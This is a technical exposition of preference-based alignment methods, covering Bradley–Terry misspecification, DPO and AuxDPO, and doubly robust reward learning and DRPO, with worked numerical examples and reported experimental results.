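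Some developers replace the individual labels on each pair with the majority label before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the ranking to the Copeland rule, which counts how many other responses a response beats by majority, however narrowly. But keeping every label may not make a reward model reflect disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similarly large reward differences whether annotators agreed or disagreed on a pair, even after training on all the individual labels. A well-fitted model would predict a small difference for an evenly split pair, whether or not the rest of the preferences follow Bradley–Terry, so the large differences may reflect poor fitting as well as misspecification.

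Suppose preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If raters compare every pair equally often, the pseudo-true rewards are all equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If raters compare A with B and B with C ten times as often as they compare C with A, the model predicts that A beats C 78% of the time, but the true rate is 30%. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Bradley–Terry reward models did about as well as random guessing on cyclic test data.

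**Position effects.** Suppose responses A and B are equally good, but raters pick whichever they see first 60% of the time. If A always comes first, the fitted model gives it a reward 0.41 higher than B's. Randomizing the order removes this advantage, but with the same 0.41 shift in log-odds, pooling both orders shrinks a true reward gap of 2 to 1.94. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders, as *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* does, recovers exactly 2. Automated raters can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues report that preference models that read two responses in sequence remain highly sensitive to their order, even after training on shuffled pairs.

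The Bradley–Terry model allows only two outcomes, so the developer has to decide how to handle ties. Suppose 40% of raters prefer A, 10% prefer B and 50% call it a tie. Discarding the ties gives A 80% of the remaining votes and a reward gap of 1.39. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives A 65% and a gap of 0.62. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* cites two extensions of the model, Davidson's from 1970 for ties and Davidson and Beaver's from 1977 for order effects.

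Finally, a suitable reward may exist, but the developer's model class may be too small to represent it. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so any limit on the policy also limits the reward.

### DPO with perfect labels and a limited policy

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, isolate this last failure. They assume unlimited data and labels that follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a true reward r*, so the only source of error is a policy class that is too small.

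If a policy could set the probability of every response freely, its implicit reward β log(π(y | x)/α(y | x)) could match any reward, up to an additive constant for each prompt. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so it can express only some rewards. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO projects r* onto the set of rewards the model can express by minimizing the same sum of KL divergences as before, weighted by how often each pair was compared. DPO finds the right policy whatever these counts are if r* is in the set, but otherwise the policy it finds generally depends on them.

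Their example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The anchor policy has θ = 0, so each response has probability 1/3 and the average reward is 1.0. At β = 1, each pair calls for a different θ:

| Pair | True reward gap | Implicit reward gap | θ that fits this pair |
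|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 2θ | −0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | −θ | −2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | θ | 1 |

Response 2 is the best, so a good policy needs a negative θ. But with 5 comparisons of responses 1 and 2, 5 of responses 2 and 3, and 50 of responses 1 and 3, the last pair dominates and DPO converges to θ = 0.40. The probabilities of the three responses become 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, so response 2 is now less likely than both response 1 and response 3, the worst. Training lowers the average reward from 1.0 to 0.895.

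With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO reaches θ = −0.43 and the failure disappears. The best response gets probability 0.48 and the average reward rises to 1.17.

Balanced counts do not always solve the problem. If the anchor policy has θ = 2, it gives response 1 a probability of 0.87 and response 2 only 0.02. The same balanced data again lower θ by 0.43, but most of the probability that response 1 loses now goes to response 3, the worst of the three, and the average reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87. Real datasets often have just one labelled pair per prompt and are rarely balanced.

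The original anchor has good coverage, giving every response a probability of 1/3, but the failure still occurs. Two-stage training would avoid it if the separate reward model learned r* exactly. The second stage would then choose from the same limited set of policies, which includes the anchor. Since the anchor has zero KL penalty, the chosen policy's average reward can't be lower than the anchor's.

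### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues repair DPO with AuxDPO, which adds an auxiliary number δ(x, y) to the implicit reward of every response in the training data. Unrestricted offsets could fit all the labels by themselves, leaving the policy nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that, to a first approximation, would not change which policy in the class is best for the penalized objective. Formally, the average of δ(x, y) times the gradient of log α(y | x), over prompts and responses from the anchor policy, must be zero.

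In the three-response example with the uniform anchor, this condition forces responses 1 and 2 to have equal offsets. The true rewards split into (1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0). The policy can express the first part with θ = −0.5, and the offsets supply the second. All three pairs then fit perfectly, so their frequencies no longer affect the result. AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 and an average reward of 1.20 with both sets of counts. With the unbalanced counts, two other DPO variants still lowered the average reward to 0.969. These were identity preference optimization (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, and DPOP, which penalizes drops in the probability of chosen responses.

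The approximation behind AuxDPO is accurate only when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the anchor. At β = 1, the exact optimum of the penalized objective in this example is near θ = −1, with an average reward of 1.42. AuxDPO moved θ in the right direction but only about halfway to this optimum.

For language models, AuxDPO can't enforce the condition on the offsets exactly, so it adds a penalty for violating it within each training batch. The experiments compare the methods on three open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Before preference training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. After training on UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, it scored 39.3% with AuxDPO, 32.6% with DPOP, 31.7% with IPO and 27.1% with DPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, it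 scored 52.0% with AuxDPO and 46.6% with DPO.

They also measured how often each model gave the better of two responses a higher probability, using MMLU-Pro and RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all 12 combinations of model, test and training data, but it was not always the best method. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 trained on UltraFeedback, IPO raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 14.6% and AuxDPO by 12.5%.

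These results suggest that AuxDPO is useful, but they don't establish that it works by removing misspecification. Nobody knows whether the real labels follow a Bradley–Terry model, and two extra numbers per record might help in other ways, such as by absorbing label noise. Experiments in which Gopalan and colleagues trained only part of the network support the misspecification explanation better. AuxDPO performed significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights, which is where limited expressive power should hurt DPO most. AuxDPO also needs more memory, reserving about 81 GiB on most of the graphics processors in the 8-billion-parameter runs, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

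## Weighting and imputing the reward-learning loss

When the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified, the fitted reward depends on which pairs raters compared. In doubly robust reward learning, the developer therefore chooses a target distribution over pairs. The estimate converges to the pseudo-true reward, which is the closest Bradley–Terry fit on that distribution, if either the propensities or the preference model is correct. There is no "true" reward to recover, because no Bradley–Terry reward fits g* exactly.

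Let τ(x, y, y′) be a pair's share of comparisons under the target distribution, and let ρ(x, y, y′) be its propensity, which is its share under the process that produced the log. If the target pairs are drawn independently from the opponent policy, the fitted reward ranks responses by their win rate against that opponent, as the earlier result on Borda scores implies. If they are drawn from the policy in training, the reward fits best on the responses that this policy currently generates.

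More data can't settle the choice of τ, because different targets can produce different rankings, each correct for its own target. In the D, E, F example, lowering F's share of the sampled responses from 4% to 2% reversed the order of D and E. Mild weights of about 1.04 on comparisons of D with E and 0.51 on comparisons with F have the same effect.

### Weighting the loss

For a record with label z and reward gap d = r(x, y) − r(x, y′), the logistic loss is

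log(1 + e^d) − z × d,

which is the reward-model loss from before, rearranged. The importance-weighted loss multiplies each record's loss by τ/ρ̂, where ρ̂ is the estimated propensity, and averages over the log. With correct propensities, this average converges to the loss under τ. If the reward model can fit g* exactly, the weights only add variance.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use such weights to counter overoptimization, in which a reward model's scores keep rising during training while people like the responses no better, or even less. They assume that the human reward lies outside the reward model's class. More labels then bring the fit closer to the best approximation on the SFT model's pairs, but the policy now produces different responses, for which a different approximation is best,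 and the gap between the two approximations remains however large the dataset is.

Their remedy takes pairs from the current policy π as the target. With μ for the SFT model that generated the data, the weight is

[π(y | x) × π(y′ | x)] / [μ(y | x) × μ(y′ | x)].

The weight doesn't depend on the label because raters judge a given pair the same way wherever it came from. The method refits the reward model with fresh weights after each block of policy updates and needs no new labels. On a summarization task and a chatbot task, it outperformed PPO, DPO and two related methods. Ackermann and colleagues caution that correcting the reward model doesn't guarantee convergence to the best policy.

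The bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest weight. One standard way to limit the variance is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. For example, a power of 0.5 turns a weight of 100 into 10. This amounts to targeting a distribution of pairs between the logged one and the policy's own.

### Adding imputed labels

The logistic loss is linear in the label. A label of 0.7 gives the same loss as averaging over ten raters, seven of whom prefer the first response. A developer can therefore put a predicted probability ĝ in place of a label that nobody collected, and then use the real labels to correct the prediction. The doubly robust loss is

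average over target pairs of [log(1 + e^d) − ĝ × d] − average over records of (τ/ρ̂) × (Z − ĝ) × d.

The first average needs no labels, so the developer can generate as many target pairs as the budget allows. The second multiplies each weighted residual by the reward gap. As before, the developer should fit ĝ and compute the residuals on separate records.

In the limit, the two averages combine into an ordinary logistic loss over the target pairs, in which each pair has the implied label

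ĝ + (ρ/ρ̂) × (g* − ĝ).

The implied label is g* if the propensities are correct, because the ratio is then 1, or if the preference model is correct, because the second term is then zero. In either case, minimizing the loss leads to the pseudo-true reward under τ. If both are wrong, the implied label differs from g* by (1 − ρ/ρ̂) × (ĝ − g*), the same product of errors as when each response has its own score.

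Suppose the log in the earlier A, B, C example contains the pairs A–B, B–C and A–C in the ratio 1:1:10, and the developer wants equal shares. The wrong preference model is a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the log without weights, and the wrong propensities come from assuming that the log already has equal shares. The table gives the limiting reward gap between A and B, which should be 0.46 for this target.

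| Propensities | Preference model | Direct method | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| right | wrong | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| wrong | right | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The direct method does badly here because fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to labels imputed by another Bradley–Terry reward returns the original reward, whatever the target. Imputation can only help if ĝ is more flexible than the reward, for example a model that reads both responses together. When both parts are wrong, the correction has no effect either, because an unweighted Bradley–Terry fit has already balanced its residuals in every direction the reward can vary.

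Even the correct value of 0.46 implies that A beats B 61% of the time, when the true figure is 73%. Double robustness removes the errors from having the wrong pairs, but not the error from fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to preferences that no such reward can describe.

A loss can also be insensitive to errors in its auxiliary models but still depend on the existence of a reward. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines people's choices with the time they take to make them. Its loss is Neyman-orthogonal, so small errors in the preliminary reward and the predicted decision times have no first-order effect on the final reward. But the method assumes that the same reward gap governs both the choice and the time.

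### Implied labels outside the range from 0 to 1

In the limit, correct propensities make the implied label a probability. In a finite log it can be almost any number. For a given pair it equals

ĝ + (observed share / ρ̂) × (average label − ĝ).

Suppose a pair has a propensity of 1 in 1,000 and appears once in a log of 100 records, so its observed share is ten times its propensity. If ĝ is 0.6 and the rater chose the first response, the implied label is 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.6. If the rater chose the second, it is −5.4. Pairs with the same ĝ that never appear keep the imputed label of 0.6. These labels are correct on average over all the logs that might have arisen, but a developer has only one log.

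With a label of 4.6, the loss log(1 + e^d) − 4.6d has no lower bound, because it falls by about 3.6 for each unit increase in the reward gap d once d is large. The importance-weighted loss avoids this problem because it can't fall below zero. The problem is likely to arise with language data, where nearly every pair of long responses has an expected count far below one and appears once or not at all.

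In practice, a network that scores many responses with the same parameters can't widen one reward gap freely, and a penalty on large rewards gives the loss a lower bound. Clipping the implied labels to the range from 0 to 1 also bounds the loss, but the clipped labels no longer average to g*, so consistency depends on ĝ again. Capping the weights has the same drawback and may not be enough, because a ratio of 2 instead of 10 still gives an implied label of 1.4.

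### The same correction for DPO

Replacing only the reward gap d with DPO's implicit reward gap h gives a doubly robust DPO loss. Here h is β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios of policy to anchor. In Kim and colleagues' form of the DPO gradient, each sampled pair pushes the policy in proportion to the true preference probability minus the modelled one, σ(h). Weighting changes how much each pair counts in the average, and imputation replaces the true probability with the implied label.

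The loss's lack of a lower bound matters more here, because a policy can widen the margin h indefinitely by driving the probability of one response towards zero. In ordinary DPO, the gradient of a record's loss with respect to h shrinks towards zero as the policy increasingly favors the response preferred in that record. With an implied label of 4.6, the gradient's magnitude never drops below 3.6.

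The weights correct for the sampling policy but not for the anchor policy. In the A, B, C example at β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the anchor's odds of A over B by about 11 with the logged pairs and by about 100 when the pairs are weighted to equal shares. If the anchor favours B by 50 to 1, the trained policy favours B by between 4 and 5 to 1 without the weights, and A by 2 to 1 with them. With any weighting of the records, a different anchor would give different odds.

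Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, separate the two roles for IPO, whose optimal policy has a closed form. In the notation used here, it is proportional to

α(y | x) × exp(average of g*(x, y, z) / β), over responses z from the sampling policy.

The sampling policy affects only the average win rate in the exponent, and the anchor affects only the factor multiplying the exponential. For DPO, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives a similar result without assuming a Bradley–Terry model, in which training adds probability to the anchor where chosen responses are more common than rejected ones. Reweighting the pairs changes the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, but not the anchor.

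Weights let a developer imitate any sampling policy that the log covers, but Chen, He and colleagues prove that no single target policy suits all preferences for IPO. For any fixed sampling policy, there are preferences under which some response beats every other by majority but IPO doesn't rank it first. For any particular preferences with such a response, some sampling policy makes IPO rank it first, but finding that policy requires already knowing something about the preferences.

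They also identify a condition under which the target doesn't affect the order. If response X ranks above Y and Y ranks above Z, then X must beat Z at least as often as X beats Y and at least as often as Y beats Z. Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy this condition. The preferences among D, E and F don't, which is why a small change in sampling could reverse their order.

Some weighted versions of DPO don't correct for sampling. Weighted preference optimization multiplies the DPO loss by the current policy's probabilities without dividing by the propensities. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is a valid correction only if the model that generated the data was uniform over responses. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to pairs whose reasoning looks unreliable. These weights reflect trust in a label and don't account for how the pair was sampled.

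### Scores that lose the guarantee

The derivation relied on linearity in the preference probabilities. A policy's win rate, the target of DRPO, is also linear because it is an average of g*. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that the win rate of a policy that generates N responses and keeps the best-scoring one also needs no Bradley–Terry assumption. Other common summaries of preferences are not linear, so correct propensities are not enough for them.

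Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues work out the general case in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*. They rank language models from votes on pairs of answers. For each prompt, a function F turns the preference probabilities for all pairs of models into one score per model, and a "generalized average ranking score" is the average of F over prompts. They consider three main choices of F:

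- the Borda score, a model's average win rate against the others;
- a Bradley–Terry score, the least-squares fit to the log-odds;
- rank centrality, the long-run share of time that a rater would spend on each model if the rater kept switching between models at random, in proportion to the preference probabilities.

The estimator plugs the preference model into F and then adds a correction for each labelled pair. The correction is the residual divided by the pair's propensity and multiplied by the slope of F (how fast the score changes with that pair's preference probability). If both auxiliary models are accurate enough, the estimator has the lowest possible large-sample variance and gives valid confidence intervals.

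For Borda scores the slope is constant, and the estimator is the usual doubly robust one. For log-odds the slope at an imputed probability p is 1/(p(1 − p)), so it depends on the imputation. Suppose raters prefer one response 90% of the time, which is a log-odds of 2.20. The table shows what the corrected estimate converges to as the data grow, given perfect propensities.

| Imputed probability | Log-odds before correction | Log-odds after correction |
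|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 2.01 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.89 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | −4.50 |

The correction uses a linear approximation to the log-odds curve at the imputed probability. The approximation error is small when the imputed probability is close to the true one, but farther away the correction falls short or overshoots. An overconfident imputation of 0.99 yields an estimate with the wrong sign.

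Frauen and colleagues bound the remaining bias by the product of the errors in the preference model and the propensities, plus the square of the preference model's error. Their theory therefore requires the squared error to vanish faster than n^(−1/2). Knowing the propensities exactly removes the product but not the square, so log-odds and rank centrality scores are orthogonal but not doubly robust. For Borda scores, the squared term is zero because the score is linear in the preference probabilities.

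The guarantee therefore holds for only one of the two definitions of the closest Bradley–Terry model, the KL version, which reward-model training uses. This version chooses rewards so that certain averages of σ(d) match the same averages of g*. The resulting reward is a nonlinear function of the preferences, but finding it only requires estimating averages in which g* enters linearly, and the doubly robust loss estimates those correctly. The least-squares version loses the guarantee because it takes the log-odds of each preference probability before averaging.

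A developer who needs log-odds can also compute a doubly robust win rate and then convert it. This gives the log-odds of the average win rate, which generally differs from the average of the per-prompt log-odds. For example, if one model beats another 99% of the time on half the prompts and 50% of the time on the rest, the average log-odds is 2.30, but the overall win rate is 74.5%, whose log-odds is 1.07.

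### How the corrected scores performed

Frauen and colleagues first compared their estimator with the direct method on synthetic votes among three items, with wins, losses and ties. Both methods used the same preference model, fitted with gradient-boosted trees. The results below are for 1,000 prompts, averaged over 100 runs. Coverage is how often the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores.

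| Score | Error, direct | Error, corrected | Coverage, direct | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.38 | 0.15 | 17% | 94% |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.62 | 0.25 | 9% | 90% |
| Rank centrality | 0.52 | 0.27 | 12% | 91% |

The correction cut the error by more than half for two of the scores and by nearly half for rank centrality. With 3,000 prompts, coverage reached 97% for Borda scores and 95% for rank centrality but stayed at 90% for Bradley–Terry scores. The steep slope of the log-odds may explain the shortfall, although with 100 runs the coverage estimates are uncertain by several percentage points. The simulations don't test double robustness, because their preference model is flexible enough to learn the true preferences and they never combine correct propensities with a preference model that stays wrong.

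In another simulation, Frauen and colleagues varied how badly the Bradley–Terry model fits. They generated votes among four items on 2,000 prompts and added a cyclic term to the log-odds, with strength γ from 0 (an exact Bradley–Terry model) to 4. They compared the direct method, the unrestricted correction, and a restricted correction that assumes the Bradley–Terry model holds. All three start from the same least-squares scores, and the two corrections differ only in how they scale the residuals. At γ = 0 the restricted correction was the most accurate, because a correct assumption lowers the variance. Once the preferences departed from Bradley–Terry, the unrestricted correction did better than the other two.

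The paper also analyses real votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. The data contain 32,980 prompts with one comparison each, covering 20 models, or an average of about 174 comparisons per pair of models. The corrected and direct estimates gave similar rankings, both close to the published one. But the direct method's confidence intervals had almost no width, which is implausible with so few votes per pair. The Bradley–Terry scores gave a ranking further from the published one. The true ranking is unknown, so these results show that the choice of score matters, but not which score is best.

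A developer who controls data collection can set the propensities and therefore know them exactly. Frauen and colleagues derive a rule that labels a pair more often when raters disagree about it and when it strongly influences the scores, while keeping every propensity above a chosen minimum. In simulations, the rule had a slightly lower average error than random labelling for all three scores, but the differences were within the experiment's uncertainty.

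### Comparisons inferred from behaviour

Weighting is especially tempting when nobody designed the comparisons. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, estimate tastes from 311,089 purchases by 23,721 customers of a Taiwanese wine retailer. If a customer bought one category of wine but not another, they record a preference for the first. They then fit a logistic model of reward differences, letting rewards vary between customers, and weight each comparison by the inverse of its estimated propensity.

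Estimating a separate propensity for every pair would take too much data. They assume instead that each category's chance of coming to a customer's attention depends on its attributes, and that a pair's propensity is the product of its two categories' chances. For speed, they draw a comparison at each training step with probability proportional to its weight, then make an unweighted update.

The model was tested on whether customers later bought the new categories it recommended. Its top recommendation was right 4.1% of the time, against 3.0% for recommending the most popular category. Its top 40 recommendations captured 21.4% of new purchases, against 19.9% for recommending by popularity. These results support personalization, but they don't show that weighting helped, because the weighted model wasn't compared with an unweighted one. The method also has no imputed labels to fall back on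 if the propensities are wrong.

Those propensities may be unreliable because a comparison enters the data only if the customer bought exactly one of the two categories. A category that everyone sees but few people like therefore looks as if customers rarely saw it, and the method gives its comparisons extra weight. The estimated propensity mixes exposure with taste, which the weights were meant to separate.

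Adding imputation doesn't solve this kind of problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, trained reward models on simulated signals such as whether a user copies a single response. Users copied some of the responses they liked and no others, with a probability that depended on their true preference. One baseline was a standard doubly robust loss that treated every uncopied response as disliked.

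This loss explained 10.3% of the variance in true preferences on HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated responses, compared with 11.8% for the same model without correction. It did better than the uncorrected model on UltraFeedback (23.1% against 14.6%) and worse on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset (50.1% against 55.4%). A method that jointly models the user's preference and the chance that the user acts explained 31.1%, 52.1% and 78.7% on the three datasets, respectively. The recorded labels in these data are often wrong, and whether a user acts depends on the preference being estimated. The preference model and the weights are then both estimated from the same distorted labels, so neither can correct the other.

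## A doubly robust estimate of a policy's win rate

Doubly robust reward learning still ends in a Bradley–Terry reward, whether or not one fits the preferences. DRPO gives up the reward as a target. Xu and colleagues, who presented the method at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, train the policy to maximize its total preference, or win rate against the opponent policy, and use the preference model only as a tool for estimating it:

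p*(π) = average of g*(x, y, z), over prompts x, responses y from π and responses z from μ.

Here μ is both the sampling policy and the opponent. "Correct" therefore means correct about winning against the model that generated the data.

In the A, B, C example, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time. If μ produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, then against a random response from μ, A wins 61.9% of the time, B wins 56.9% and C wins 41.1% (identical responses count as a coin flip). A target policy that produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a total preference of 0.583.

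### Building the estimator

The direct method uses ĝ to predict how the target policy's responses would fare against the two logged ones. For a record (x, Y₁, Y₂, Z), it computes

½ × [average of ĝ(x, y, Y₁) + average of ĝ(x, y, Y₂)], over responses y from π.

The logged responses are samples from the opponent, so the developer doesn't need to know μ. But any error in ĝ carries over into the estimate. Suppose ĝ is a Bradley–Terry reward fit to another dataset in which nobody compared A with C. It correctly predicts how often A beats B and B beats C, but wrongly predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. The direct method then converges to 0.662.

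Weighting uses the labels and no predictions. With w(y) = π(y | x)/μ̂(y | x), the contribution of a record is

½ × [w(Y₁) × Z + w(Y₂) × (1 − Z)].

Only the winner's weight remains, so the estimate is half the average weight of the winning responses. In the example, the correct weights are 3 for A, 1 for B and 0.2 for C, so a record contributes 1.5 if A wins, 0.5 if B wins and 0.1 if C wins.

This works because, for a fixed prompt, the expected value of w(Y₁) × Z is Σ μ(y) μ(z) [π(y)/μ̂(y)] g*(y, z), which equals p*(π) if μ̂ = μ. The term w(Y₂) × (1 − Z) has the same expected value because it is the same record read in the opposite order. With 1,000 records from the example, using both orders instead of one reduces the standard error from 0.031 to 0.018.

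DRPO's estimator adds a weighted residual to the direct method:

½ × [average of ĝ(x, y, Y₁) + average of ĝ(x, y, Y₂)] + ½ × [w(Y₁) − w(Y₂)] × [Z − ĝ(x, Y₁, Y₂)].

The second weight has a minus sign because reversing a pair reverses the sign of its residual. A label matters only if the target policy has changed the two responses' probabilities by different factors.

In one example record, A came first, C came second and the rater chose C. With the flawed preference model, the direct part is 0.595. Multiplying the residual, 0 − 0.88, by half the weight difference, 1.4, gives −1.232, so the record contributes 0.595 − 1.232 = −0.637. If the rater had chosen A, the record would have contributed 0.763. Single contributions can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and only their average estimates a probability.

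The table shows what each estimator converges to. The wrong propensities assume that μ produces the three responses equally often.

| Propensities | Preference model | Direct method | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| right | wrong | 0.662 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| wrong | right | 0.583 | 0.438 | 0.583 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.662 | 0.438 | 0.620 |

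### Proof of both halves

For a fixed prompt, the expected value of the correction is

½ Σ μ(y) μ(z) [w(y) − w(z)] [g*(y, z) − ĝ(y, z)].

Swapping the names y and z in the part with w(z) turns it into the part with w(y), provided that ĝ, like g*, gives complementary answers when the responses change places. The correction is therefore Σ μ(y) μ(z) w(y) [g*(y, z) − ĝ(y, z)]. Adding the direct part and writing out the weight gives

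Σ π(y) μ(z) × {ĝ(y, z) + [μ(y)/μ̂(y)] × [g*(y, z) − ĝ(y, z)]}.

As in the earlier proofs, this equals p*(π) if the propensities are correct (the ratio is 1 and ĝ cancels) or if the preference model is correct (the last bracket is zero). When both are wrong, subtracting p*(π) leaves

bias = Σ π(y) μ(z) × [1 − μ(y)/μ̂(y)] × [ĝ(y, z) − g*(y, z)].

This is the product of a weight error and a preference-model error. In the example it is 0.036, the difference between 0.620 and 0.583. The argument relies on the two logged responses being independent draws from μ.

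DRPO weights only one response in each pair, because the other already comes from the right distribution. When reward learning targets pairs in which both responses come from the current policy, the weight is a product of two ratios, one for each response. If each ratio is 10, that weight is 100, while DRPO's is 10.

The weight error in the formula doesn't depend on z, so ĝ's errors matter only after averaging over the opponent's responses. A preference model can be wrong about every pair and still cause no bias if it correctly predicts each response's overall win rate against μ. By the earlier result on Borda scores, a Bradley–Terry reward predicts these win rates correctly in the limit if the developer fits it to the same log and it can take any value for each response. In the example, such a fit would misjudge A against B and A against C, but the direct method would still converge to 0.583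 without any weights. So a failure of the Bradley–Terry model biases the direct method for this target only when combined with another problem, such as a reward network that is too restricted or, as in the table, training data with different pairs.

### How large the error is

Xu and colleagues derive the estimator's mean squared error under two conditions. One is coverage, which means that π/μ and π/μ̂ both stay below some constant 1/ε. The other is that ĝ and μ̂ come from data independent of the records in the average, which cross-fitting can arrange. The mean squared error is then the sum of four parts:

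- the efficiency bound, which is the variance of the estimator's contributions with both models correct, divided by n;
- extra variance of order ‖ĝ − g*‖/n from errors in the preference model;
- extra variance of order ‖μ̂/μ − 1‖/n from errors in the propensities;
- squared bias, of order ‖μ̂/μ − 1‖² × ‖ĝ − g*‖².

The double bars denote root mean squared errors over the logged data. Everything except the squared bias shrinks as the number of records grows, and the squared bias is zero if either model is correct, so the estimate is doubly robust.

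If both errors go to zero and their product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the mean squared error approaches the efficiency bound, the lowest value achievable in large samples. With 1,000 records from the example, the bound corresponds to a standard error of 0.0114, compared with 0.018 for weighting. The bound applies when the developer knows nothing about μ beyond the log. A developer who can draw responses from μ freely could average over many opponents instead of the two in each record, but in this example that lowers the standard error only to 0.0113.

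### From an estimate to a policy

To train a policy, DRPO maximizes the estimated total preference minus β × KL(π ‖ μ̂), so the estimated sampling policy also serves as the anchor. Xu and colleagues measure success by the gap between the total preference of the best policy in the class and that of the trained policy π̂. They assume coverage for every policy in the class and a finite VC index v, a measure of how flexible the class is. They don't assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds. The gap is then at most of order

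β + √(v/n) + v/n + ‖μ̂/μ − 1‖ × ‖ĝ − g*‖.

The proof is short. Let π° be the best policy in the class. Since π̂ has the highest penalized estimate, π° can beat it only through errors in the estimates or through the penalty, and the gap is at most

2 × (largest estimation error over the class) + β × KL(π° ‖ μ̂).

Coverage keeps the KL divergence below log(1/ε), which gives the β term. The largest estimation error has a random part, which produces the two terms with v, and a systematic part, which is the product of the two models' errors. The random part depends on the whole class because optimization favors policies whose win rates happen to be overestimated. A network with a billion weights can have a VC index far larger than the number of labels in any human-labeled dataset, so the bound is informative about the limit but not about the loss on a real dataset. The bound also hides a factor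 of 1/ε that multiplies the product and both terms with v.

Double robustness isn't enough for consistency because of the β term. DRPO finds the policy with the highest total preference only if β shrinks to zero as the data grow. Otherwise it converges to a policy that gives up some total preference to stay closer to the anchor. In the A, B, C example, the best policy always answers A and has a total preference of 0.619. With perfect estimates and μ as the anchor, DRPO's policy reaches 0.508 at β = 1, 0.569 at β = 0.1, 0.602 at β = 0.04 and 0.618 at β = 0.01.

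The bound doesn't require the policy class to be able to express any particular reward, an advantage over DPO. In the three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues, pair counts in the ratio 5:5:50 led DPO to make the best response the least likely. The same ratio results from independent draws from a sampling policy that gives the best response probability 1/21 and the other two 10/21 each. Against that policy, the best response, with reward 2, wins 79% of the time, while the responses with rewards 1 and 0 win 60% and 37%. A consistent estimate of total preference therefore moves the policy's single parameter in the right direction.

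### The training algorithm

The developer fixes ĝ and μ̂ before training the policy. ĝ can be a Bradley–Terry reward model, a more general preference model or a language model acting as judge. μ̂ can be the true sampling policy if the developer has it, or else a model fine-tuned on the logged responses. According to *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, the slides for a conference talk by Xu, Ye and colleagues, developers usually use a pre-trained or SFT model as μ̂.

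The developer then doubles the dataset by adding a swapped copy of each record, (x, Y₂, Y₁, 1 − Z), so the code only has to handle the first response. Training repeats these steps on each batch:

1. For each prompt, draw a few fresh responses Y* from the current policy. Xu and colleagues used three for summarization and two for dialogue.
2. For the direct part, multiply log π(Y* | x) by ĝ(x, Y*, Y₂) and average. The gradient raises the probability of fresh responses in proportion to their predicted chance of beating the logged one.
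3. For the correction, compute the weight π(Y₁ | x)/μ̂(Y₁ | x), clip it to the range from 0.04 to 2.5, and multiply it by the residual Z − ĝ(x, Y₁, Y₂). Treat the result as a fixed number (a "stopped gradient") and multiply it by log π(Y₁ | x).
4. Estimate the KL penalty from the fresh responses as the average of ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = μ̂(Y* | x)/π(Y* | x).
5. Update the policy to increase the sum of the direct part and the correction, minus β times the penalty. The experiments used β = 0.04.

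The stopped gradient in step 3 leaves the update unchanged as long as clipping doesn't bind, because the gradient of π/μ̂ is π/μ̂ times the gradient of log π. When clipping does bind, the stopped gradient lets a response outside the range keep some influence on the update, with a weight of 2.5 or 0.04, whereas differentiating the clipped weight itself would give it none. As with any capped weight, the guarantee depends on ĝ again when clipping binds.

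The penalty in step 4 comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Both the penalty and the plain log-ratio average to KL(π ‖ μ̂), but only the log-ratio can be negative for individual responses. If the policy gives a response twice the anchor's probability, the penalty is 0.19 and the log-ratio is 0.69. If it gives half the anchor's probability, the penalty is 0.31 and the log-ratio is −0.69.

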